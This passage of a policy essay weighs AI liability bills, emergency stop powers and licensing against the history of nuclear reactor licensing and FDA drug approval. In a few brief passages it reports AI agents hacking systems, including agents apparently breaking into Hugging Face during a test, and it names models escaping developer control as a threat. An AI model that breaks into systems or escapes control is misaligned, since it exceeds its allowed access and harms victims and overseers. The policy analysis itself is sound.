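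The Council on Foreign Relations compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hawley objects to the whole idea, and MeriTalk reported that he said "no, no, no" to companies writing their own regulations and to the antitrust exemption that some executives want. Thomas's plan would need such an exemption for cooperation on safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a new expert agency. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same money, speed and expertise. Congress has never done so, but it has repeatedly set up industry bodies with those advantages, in fields such as electricity and horse racing.

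### Liability

Hawley would rely more on the courts. At the September hearing, he argued that AI agents are products and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay when the agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had already sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Durbin, as the Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

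On 1 October he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offenders.

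The focus on safeguards addresses a problem that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described at the hearing. Legislators wrote some criminal laws, including those on hacking, with human criminals in mind and required proof of intent. A prosecutor might be unable to show that anyone at a company intended an agent's break-in. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless.

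Hawley was still sponsoring S. 2938, the federal testing bill, and Blumenthal urged senators at the same hearing to support it. The two bills would fit together fairly well. If government testers had reported that an agent could break into computer systems, its developer could hardly claim it had no reason to know. But the tests would be classified, so a victim's lawyers might struggle to obtain the report.

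Liability has advantages over a licence because no agency has to define a safe model in advance, and a developer can choose the precautions that work best for its own systems. It also appeals to some opponents of new regulation. The Trump administration has set up a task force to consider how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

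Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Let d be the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster, H the harm the disaster would do, and c the precaution's cost. The precaution is worthwhile for society if:

d × H > c

Let A be the most the company could pay and r the chance that a court would make it pay. A company that cared only about lawsuits would take the precaution if:

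d × r × (the smaller of H and A) > c

Suppose a $200 million precaution lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $1 billion to society. A company that could pay at most $100 billion, and has an even chance of losing in court, would save only $50 million in expected damages, so it would have no financial reason to take the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit would be a much better deterrent for a hack that does $1 billion of damage, because the company could pay in full. Prison sentences for executives, which Murphy says the bill would make possible, might provide some of the missing incentive for larger disasters.

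Companies can also try to shift liability to others by contract. One large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Such a contract would not normally bind a third party that never signed it, such as Hugging Face. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

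### Who must persuade whom

A developer that needs a licence must persuade the agency before acting. Under a stop power, the developer can act unless the government persuades a court to stop it, possibly after the harm has happened. The proposals fall at different points between these two.

| Mechanism | Who makes the case, and when | Standard | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
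| Licence | Developer, to the agency, before acting | The agency's safety requirements | Developer waits |
| Thomas's industry body | Developer, to the body, before deployment | The body's safety tests | Developer waits or appeals |
| ARI's emergency order | Government, to a court, after the order takes effect | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Order ends |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, to a federal judge, before any order | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Developer continues |
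| AI Agent Accountability Act | Victim or prosecutor, to a court, usually after the harm | Developer had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards | Developer pays nothing |

The difference matters most when tests are poor. Suppose experts think each of ten models has a 10% chance of helping an amateur make a pandemic virus. An agency that demanded a risk below 1% would refuse all ten, and would probably hold back nine harmless models to stop one dangerous one, which is what worries advocates of stop powers. A judge who had to find the danger more likely than not would allow all ten, and supporters of licensing worry that one of them would be dangerous.

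Anthropic's draft would be especially hard to use in such a case, because the government would have to show that the danger was imminent. According to Truthout, the risk must also involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

ARI would let senior officials act before proving their case. An emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court considered the request. "Substantial evidence", in its usual legal sense, is also an easier standard to meet than "more likely than not". When a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settled the matter, which would put the developer in much the same position as a licence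 applicant.

### Acting in anticipation

Critics reply that a high threshold for intervention does not cover ordinary training decisions. A developer regularly decides which behaviour to reward during reinforcement learning, how securely to isolate an agent during a test, and whether to fix a minor fault or start the next run. Hardly any of these decisions creates an imminent risk of killing 50 people, though a series of bad ones might. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Truthout, doubted that the coming risks could be dealt with unless the rules changed companies' incentives to test models and fix problems.

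Advocates answer that companies change their behaviour before a court orders them to. Hawley predicted that developers who knew they would be liable would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models". Thomas adds that companies want someone to scrutinise their rivals, so at least one developer will usually favour enforcing a particular rule.

This answer is more convincing for audits than for emergency powers. A company that expects examiners every few months has a reason to keep good records and fix problems before each visit, but it may reasonably expect never to face an order that can be issued only when a catastrophe looms. The evidence on lawsuits is mixed. The provider that made its customers "solely responsible" may well have been anticipating claims, but new contract terms do not make an agent any safer. Ohm also thought that existing state law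 could already hold developers to account, and the possibility of liability did not prevent the breaches of 2026. Those breaches are only weak evidence that liability fails to deter, because companies could not yet know how courts would treat the actions of an AI agent.

Trahan may now use audits to cover some of those earlier decisions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him, which would leave the bill without its Republican co-author.

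## What licensing did to the pace of reactor building

When Senators Graham and Welch offered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model for AI in 2023, American utilities had almost stopped building reactors. President Trump blamed the NRC in a May 2025 order, stating that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 and that only two later ones had entered commercial operation, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s largely because utilities no longer needed so much new power and struggled to pay for it. Regulation also made reactors slower and more expensive to build, mostly through rules that changed after construction had begun.

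### Two permissions and changing rules

Every commercial reactor that opened in the United States before 2023 went through the older two-step licensing procedure. The regulator (the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975, then the NRC) granted the construction permit based on a preliminary design, and engineers finished the details during construction.

This let construction start early, but a utility could spend billions before it knew whether it could run the plant. It also gave opponents two chances to contest the project, since each step was a legal process, according to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Licensing* (2014). Linda Cohen studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. She blamed the two commissions, which had been unable to resolve certain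 issues.

Meanwhile the rules multiplied. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, as Pielke recounts in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. The NRC could also order changes to a half-built plant, which engineers call backfitting. Some of the new rules followed accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables, which knocked out safety equipment. The NRC responded with stricter fire protection rules, and plants that had already installed their cables had to adapt.

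*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) lists the causes of rising costs identified in a government cost database in 1988. They include a proliferation of safety rules, constant design changes in response, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers who had to redo jobs.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island had most of these problems. The Long Island Lighting Company announced it in the mid-1960s with an estimated cost of under $100 million. The company applied for a construction permit in 1968 and got it in 1973, after long hearings. By 1980, a research institute for state utility regulators expected the plant to cost at least five times the first estimate (NRRI 1980). The final cost was about $5.5 billion.

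After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began requiring evacuation plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. In February 1983 Suffolk County decided that its part of Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to help with a plan. The company tested the reactor at low power in 1985 but could not run it commercially. In February 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to New York State for $1. The NRC granted a full-power licence two months later, but the reactor never ran at full power.

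Shoreham shows that a licence condition requiring a third party's cooperation can give that party a veto. It is weaker evidence that the NRC was too strict, since the agency eventually approved the plant. The company also caused some of its own trouble. State regulators attributed about $1.4 billion of the plant's cost to mismanagement and refused to let the company charge customers for it.

### The pauses of 1971 and 1979

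Two sudden interruptions make it easier to separate the effect of waiting for a licence from other factors. In July 1971 a federal appeals court decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (2005) explains that the ruling extended the requirement for an environmental impact statement to nuclear reactors. The commission had to rewrite its procedures, and licensing almost stopped for about a year and a half.

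The ruling delayed plants already in the queue and made some of them more expensive, for example by leading utilities to add cooling towers, but it did not end the boom. Despite delays at the agency, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any earlier year.

Reactor orders fell to 28 in 1974, after the first oil shock, and to 13 in the next four years combined. Utilities later cancelled all 41. They had already cancelled dozens of projects before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident happened too late to explain why orders stopped, but it may help explain why they did not resume.

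After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences. It allowed a new plant to begin low-power tests in February 1980 and granted the first new full-power licence that August. The pause was fairly short, but Pielke, citing a study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, reports that plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median construction cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest, so the increase reflects materials, labour and engineering.

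Some of that increase would have happened without the accident. The Cato Institute notes that costs had already risen 190% across the 48 reactors that began construction from 1967 and were finished before Three Mile Island. The later plants also tended to be larger and more complicated.

### The cost studies

Komanoff compared 46 reactors completed in the 1970s with 116 coal plants in his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, which he describes on Komanoff's own website. After inflation, the cost of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, against 68% for coal. If coal's increase is a fair measure of the pressures on all power plants, the part peculiar to nuclear power was:

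2.42 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 1.44

By that estimate, factors specific to reactors added 44% to their cost in seven years. But coal is an imperfect comparison, because coal plants also faced new pollution rules. An earlier team from Harvard and MIT found nuclear costs rising two to three times as fast as coal costs, according to Multinational Monitor (1986).

The physicist Bernard Cohen (1990), in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, blamed regulation for far more, arguing that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a reactor after adjusting for inflation. Some of his best evidence concerns labour. In 1987, labour for a typical nuclear plant cost about $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $660 for the nuclear plants with the best records and $520 for a coal plant. Cohen attributed much of the difference to "regulatory turbulence", in which new requirements forced crews to stop, wait and redo their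 work.

In the same figures, the best plants had labour costs less than half those of a typical plant, even though the NRC regulated both. Some of the best plants happened to reach the expensive stages of construction before new rules arrived, but others were probably better managed. Cohen's estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of regulation.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes in more detail. They first looked at construction costs for 107 American plants and measured what happened each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Most technologies get cheaper with experience, but reactors followed roughly this pattern:

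cost after a doubling ≈ 2.15 × cost before it

Costs rose even within each of the four standard reactor designs the industry built in quantity, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. The fact that utilities kept switching to more elaborate models therefore does not fully explain the increase.

The researchers split the cost of one standard design into 61 items for the years 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase. This fits both Cohen's account of turbulence and poor management. In a survey at six plants, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and over a quarter of that lost time was due to missing materials and tools.

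They then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspections and quality checks that interrupted construction, the most direct effect of safety regulation. Another 30% came from research and redesign, which had several aims, including safety. The remaining 40% or so came from a fall in productivity that no rule had directly required.

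So regulation caused at least 30% of the increase, and probably more, since safety was one reason for the redesign and the other category may include some of regulation's indirect effects. But the containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and its safety role makes it unusual. The estimate is useful for that building but doesn't measure what licensing did to the whole industry.

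*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) makes the widest comparison, covering 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. These were 58% of all reactors ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the same name. Costs rose unusually steeply in the United States and more gently in many other countries. They fell continuously in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds, owns and runs the plants.

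South Korea also requires both a construction permit and an operating licence, and France has a two-stage authorisation, but costs in neither country rose as sharply as in the United States. Requiring permission twice therefore does not explain the American increase by itself. The countries also differed in how stable their rules were and how often the same team built the same design, which partly explains the gap in costs.

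Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that leaving out interest hides one of the main costs of slow construction. They also accused the original paper of selecting data and ignoring problems with the French figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently checked costs for South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing. The rise in American costs is well documented, but South Korea's success in controlling costs is less certain.

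### Demand, interest and management

American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades before 1973, fast enough to double in ten years. Over the next decade it grew by only about a quarter. A utility that ordered reactors in 1973 to meet doubled demand in 1983 no longer needed most of them. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, although these didn't need NRC permission.

Borrowing also became much more expensive. If a utility spends its money evenly over T years of construction and pays interest at rate r, the cost on completion is roughly:

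total cost ≈ construction cost × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Interest adds 17% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build if the rate is 5%, and 37% if the rate is 10%. At 10% over 12 years, it adds 93%. In 1980 the interest rate that American banks charged their best customers passed 20%. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, most American reactors took about twice as long to build as planned, so regulatory delays and high interest rates each increased the amount the other added to a plant's cost.

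Utilities differed widely in how well they coped with regulation. The Breakthrough Institute points to St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident but took just six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Under the same regulator, the NRC, a group of public utilities in Washington State began five reactors, finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. Komanoff (1985) blamed the industry's losses on changing regulation, but also on mediocre management and cost forecasts that reflected engineers' hopes rather than actual results.

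Waiting for permission seems to have done relatively little to stop reactor building, since orders reached a record after the pause of 1971 and 1972. Changes in safety requirements did much more, and may well have caused a third or more of the increase in costs. The higher costs made reactors an obvious thing to cancel when demand fell. If the requirements had not changed, utilities would probably have finished more of the plants they had started, but they would still have cancelled many and ordered few new ones after 1974.

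### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy built reactors throughout this period without NRC licences. Its own nuclear office approves designs and supervises construction, and the NRC only advises. *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, less than four years after Congress authorised it. Between 1976 and 1996 the Navy commissioned 62 Los Angeles-class submarines, each with one reactor, while utilities were cancelling nuclear plants.

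That record shows that strict safety standards don't have to keep an industry from building. But the Navy had advantages besides its freedom from the NRC. It was a single customer that ordered the same design repeatedly, Congress paid, and no town could demand a hearing about a submarine's reactor. The reactors also didn't have to produce electricity more cheaply than coal. Freedom from the NRC hasn't prevented recent delays, either. The Navy's first Columbia-class submarine is running more than a year late.

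### Vogtle and NuScale

According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, the combined licence introduced in 1989 was meant to remove the risk of building a plant and then failing to get permission to run it. A manufacturer could also have a standard design certified in advance. Georgia Power and its partners used both procedures for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant. They applied for the combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012.

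The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected to open Units 3 and 4 in 2016 and 2017, but Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024. The cost rose from a first estimate of $14 billion to about $35 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a sister project in South Carolina, placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project that year after spending $9 billion.

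Regulation contributed to the delays. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building. The combined licence also tied the builders to a detailed design, so the agency had to approve well over a hundred amendments during construction. But the first reactor of the same design in China, at Sanmen, didn't need an NRC licence and still took about nine years instead of the planned four or five. The builders' inexperience with the design probably mattered more than the American licence.

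Other utilities obtained combined licences and never used them. In all, the NRC issued them for 14 reactors at eight sites, and only the two at Vogtle have opened. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unattractive by the time they were licensed.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent longer with the NRC. It applied for certification of a 50-megawatt design at the end of 2016. The agency's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but certification did not follow until January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which needed another approval. NuScale has said that preparing its first application cost more than $500 million, a sum that few startups could raise. However, customers left its first project, for a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states, because the expected price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.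 The project collapsed in November 2023 because too few towns had signed up to buy the power.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make licensing quicker and cheaper. It told the NRC to revise its mission to consider the benefits of nuclear power, and it cut some fees. In the second part of his series, Pielke points out that the agency must still recover much of its budget from the companies it regulates, so an applicant can owe tens of millions of dollars.

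Trump's order of May 2025 went further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running, and it required the agency to rewrite its rules. In March 2026 the NRC finished new licensing rules for many types of reactor, about 21 months before Congress's deadline. In November it published rules that change when contested hearings start. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that a hearing will start soon after the agency accepts an objection as worth hearing, so it can run alongside the staff's technical review instead of waiting for the review to finish.

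Permits have also come faster:

| Project | Time with the NRC | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | Filed March 2024; permit March 2026 | Under construction, with completion due by February 2031 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | Review began July 2025; permit September 2026 | Needs an operating licence before it can run |
| Long Mott, Texas | Filed March 2025; permit November 2026 | Dow has not decided to build |

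The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's plant in less than 18 months, nine months faster than it had expected, according to POWER's *A Historic First* (2026). The new rules explain little of that speed. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) notes that the agency used its existing regulations and that the company submitted a 14,000-page application after years of preliminary meetings. The official review time does not include those years. TerraPower had also separated the reactor from the rest of the plant, which reduced what the NRC had to examine.

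Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the Clinch River review took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled. But the Tennessee Valley Authority, the site's owner, had held an early permit for it since 2019. The NRC also met its 18-month schedule for Long Mott, but Dow still has to decide whether the plant is worth building. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) says Dow will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and might open the plant early in the next decade. These projects show that the NRC can decide faster, but none has produced electricity yet, so it is too early to tell whether the industry will build faster.

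Companies have built quickly under a separate programme that avoids the NRC. Under another order of May 2025, the Department of Energy authorised small test reactors itself. Four reached criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). Aalo says it took eight months from breaking ground to criticality. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven new designs by late November, including two tested at a federal research centre in Nevada.

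These are mostly physics experiments with little or no power output, and a company still needs NRC approval to sell electricity from a commercial plant. The speed is still impressive, and it suggests that the ordinary process had delayed experiments the government was willing to allow. It is too early to know how the speed affected safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that the programme was "taking us back to the 1950s". In October the NRC agreed to let applicants use data from such tests, though ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that they must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.

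The agency is trying to work faster with fewer people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. The short review times of 2026 will look much less like progress if the remaining staff miss a serious flaw.

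### From reactors to AI models

Training a frontier AI model takes much less time than building a reactor. TerraPower expects construction to take about five years after its permit, so a 14-month review like the one at Clinch River would add less than a quarter to its schedule, even if no other work happened during the review. The same review before a four-month training run would more than quadruple the time to a finished model. An AI agency as fast as the NRC at its recent best would still be far too slow to approve individual runs.

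Delay would also affect AI developers differently from utilities. A utility pays interest on a half-finished reactor that it can use for nothing else, while an AI developer can use its chips for other models as it waits. But an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival's model in a day, whereas Long Island's customers could not easily buy power from a foreign reactor when Shoreham was late.

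Changing the rules midway would also be a danger in AI licensing. A developer could spend heavily on a training run that met every requirement at the start, then have to repeat part of the work. An agency could avoid this by promising to fix the requirements when a run begins, and it could keep that promise more easily than it could for a reactor because a run is much shorter. It would still need an exception for serious new dangers, as the NRC did after Browns Ferry. A developer that needed one permission to train and another to release would also run a risk like Shoreham's, of finishing a model it could not release, though it would lose months of computing rather than a decade of construction.

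Economic conditions for AI are almost the reverse of those for nuclear power in 1974. Demand for AI is growing quickly and investors are eager to pay for more computing, so a licence is unlikely to put an end to the industry, as it might if AI were already shrinking. The nuclear record therefore cannot show how much a licence would slow a booming industry. The nearest parallel is the pause after Calvert Cliffs, from which orders recovered at once.

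South Korea's apparent success depended on building similar plants repeatedly, since a regulator that has approved one reactor can examine the next copy quickly. AI developers have less opportunity to repeat a design, because each frontier model is supposed to do things the last one could not.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) treats nuclear power as a case of countries giving up a valuable technology and, in some places, losing billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Some people hope, and others fear, that governments could restrain AI in the same way. The American case only partly supports either view, because the utilities that gave up reactors in the 1970s usually had coal plants to fall back on and less need for new power than they had expected.

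## What FDA approval did to the pace of new medicines

Economists have studied the effects of FDA approval for more than fifty years. They have more data than researchers who study reactor licensing, because companies introduce dozens of new drugs a year. Much of this work examines a 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work and gave the FDA control over experiments on people. The law seems to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug within a decade. Drugs also took much longer to reach patients, but waiting for the FDA's decision probably accounted for less than half of the added time.

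### From a 60-day wait to formal approval

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without telling the government. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine for infections that contained a chemical relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). But if the FDA did not act in time, normally within 60 days, the application took effect automatically, so the 1938 system was closer to a notice requirement, with a government power to block the sale, than to a licence.

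That system kept thalidomide off the American market. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* recounts that the William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell the drug, a German sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the clinical evidence was too thin. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies, and doctors eventually identified thousands of cases worldwide.

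Americans were still harmed, because the old law barely regulated research. Merrell had given the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the FDA's knowledge, which companies could legally do as long as they called a drug experimental. The agency later identified 17 American cases of birth defects.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his hearings had also shown how weak the evidence was that many drugs worked. Thalidomide gave his bill the public support it needed. The amendments that Congress passed in October 1962 required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval and could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency had not objected. They also had to submit their plans for human trials, which the agency could stop.

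Kefauver's law might not have caught thalidomide in time. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that the required animal tests would have missed the danger, because laboratories did not commonly use the rodent strain that would have revealed it. They also thought the defects were too rare to show up in trials of the usual size. FDA control over research could still have helped, since the agency would at least have known who was receiving the drug. Kelsey's caution helped largely because patients in other countries took the drug first. An agency that delays a frontier AI model would learn much less from waiting if nobody elsewhere was using a similar one.

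### Permission to experiment and permission to sell

The FDA's control begins with the first trial in people, and eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* divides human trials into three phases.

| Stage | Usual number of people | What the company needs | What the FDA can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 80 | A filing, then 30 days without a clinical hold | Delay or stop the trial |
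| Phase 2: early evidence that the drug works | Up to a few hundred | A trial plan under the same filing | Delay or stop the trial |
| Phase 3: benefits and risks in larger groups | Several hundred to several thousand | A trial plan under the same filing | Delay or stop the trial, including for poor design |
| Application to sell | None | Explicit approval | Approve, refuse or ask for more evidence |
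| On the market | All patients who take the drug | Reports of side effects, and sometimes further studies | Change the label, restrict use or seek withdrawal |

The FDA can impose a clinical hold without proving that a trial is dangerous, for example because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, nobody may receive the drug in a proposed trial that is on hold. If the trial has already begun, the company must stop recruiting and normally take existing patients off the drug, unless the FDA thinks they would be safer staying on it.

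FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds (Revised)* (2000) also allows partial holds, which stop only some of the work under an application, and commits the agency to answer within 30 days once the company has responded to every problem. If reviewers decide that a response is incomplete, the company has to try again. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reported that the number of holds had increased by 36% since 2014. Companies may have proposed more trials over that period, so the increase alone doesn't show that the agency had become stricter.

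These powers cover something close to what AI developers call internal deployment. A drug company can't give an untested compound to volunteers in its own clinic, even if it isn't selling the compound. An AI law based on the same principle would apply as soon as a model could affect people outside the laboratory. That might happen during a test, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

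### Fewer new drugs after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%. New combinations and copies of existing drugs fell by about two-thirds.

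To estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies wanted more drugs on the market when patients bought more prescriptions and spent more on doctors. Each year the companies closed part of the gap between the number they wanted and the number they already had:

new drugs this year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already on it)

Peltzman fitted this model to the years 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about two-thirds. He then used it with prescription and spending figures for the following years to predict an average of 41 new drugs a year. The actual average was 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the 1962 amendments.

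But introductions of new drugs had already fallen from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. Measured from 27, the later fall is about 40%. Peltzman replied that changes in demand accounted for the earlier drop, and that his model predicted a recovery that did not happen.

In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, raised the more serious objection that Peltzman's model included demand for drugs but not how hard they were to discover. If chemists had already found most of the easy ones by 1962, his method would have wrongly attributed the shortage of new drugs to the law. Martin Baily had earlier tried to allow for this by using the number of recent discoveries as a sign that good ideas were running out. When Grabowski and his co-authors added five more years of data, that measure no longer predicted anything, so they needed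 another way to separate the law's effect from the effect of drugs becoming harder to discover.

### Britain as a comparison

The comparison country was Britain, which also had a strong drug industry and high medical standards. If chemists were running out of ideas, British companies would suffer too. Thalidomide had also frightened British doctors and manufacturers, probably more than American ones because the drug had been on sale in Britain. British companies could use the same improved, but more expensive, safety tests. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971.

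Grabowski and colleagues measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced for every million dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British figure captures everything except American regulation, the law's effect on the cost of a new drug was roughly:

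(0.232 ÷ 0.039) ÷ (0.408 ÷ 0.144) ≈ 2.1

More detailed statistical models gave estimates of 1.8 to 2.3. By these estimates, the law caused more than a third of the total increase in cost.

The true effect could be larger. Many British companies designed drugs with American customers in mind, so the 1962 law probably raised their costs too and made the gap between the countries look smaller. Britain introduced its own efficacy requirement in 1971, and its productivity fell by 58% from the late 1960s to the early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States. But the researchers had British figures for only two years before the American law, which is too short a period to show that the two industries had been moving together. The British comparison is still much better evidence than Peltzman's projection, and a doubling of costs is a reasonable estimate.

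Some patients waited a long time for drugs that were already available abroad. According to a 1979 article in *Regulation*, a magazine later taken over by the Cato Institute, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. The article attributed this partly to a backlog in one FDA division, which new managers later cleared. The delay may have been due as much to how the agency ran that division as to the law.

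### Ineffective drugs and public trust

A fall in the number of drugs would matter less if most of the missing ones were useless. The 1962 law required the FDA to re-examine drugs it had cleared only for safety. Thirty panels of experts assembled by the National Academy of Sciences reviewed about 3,400 formulations and found that only 12% worked for everything their manufacturers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

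Peltzman had found far fewer ineffective drugs. He used ratings from hospitals, state agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that, both before and after the law, less than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective. The two findings can be reconciled because the FDA's review covered many combinations and reformulated products, while Peltzman looked at original compounds, which were more likely to be useful.

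Even the FDA's figure leaves much of the decline unexplained. If a third of the 41.5 new compounds introduced each year before 1963 were useless and all of those introduced afterwards worked, the number of useful new drugs would still have fallen from about 28 to 16 a year, or by 42%. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, a net cost equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases. His calculation left out any improvement in safety.

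Supporters of FDA approval also argue that without the trust it created, patients might refuse good new drugs along with bad ones. Peltzman acknowledged that the law could in theory have increased demand enough to bring more drugs to market, but he found no strong evidence that Americans used each new drug more than before. Figures from Grabowski and colleagues are consistent with his finding. New compounds introduced from 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 accounted for 5.5%.

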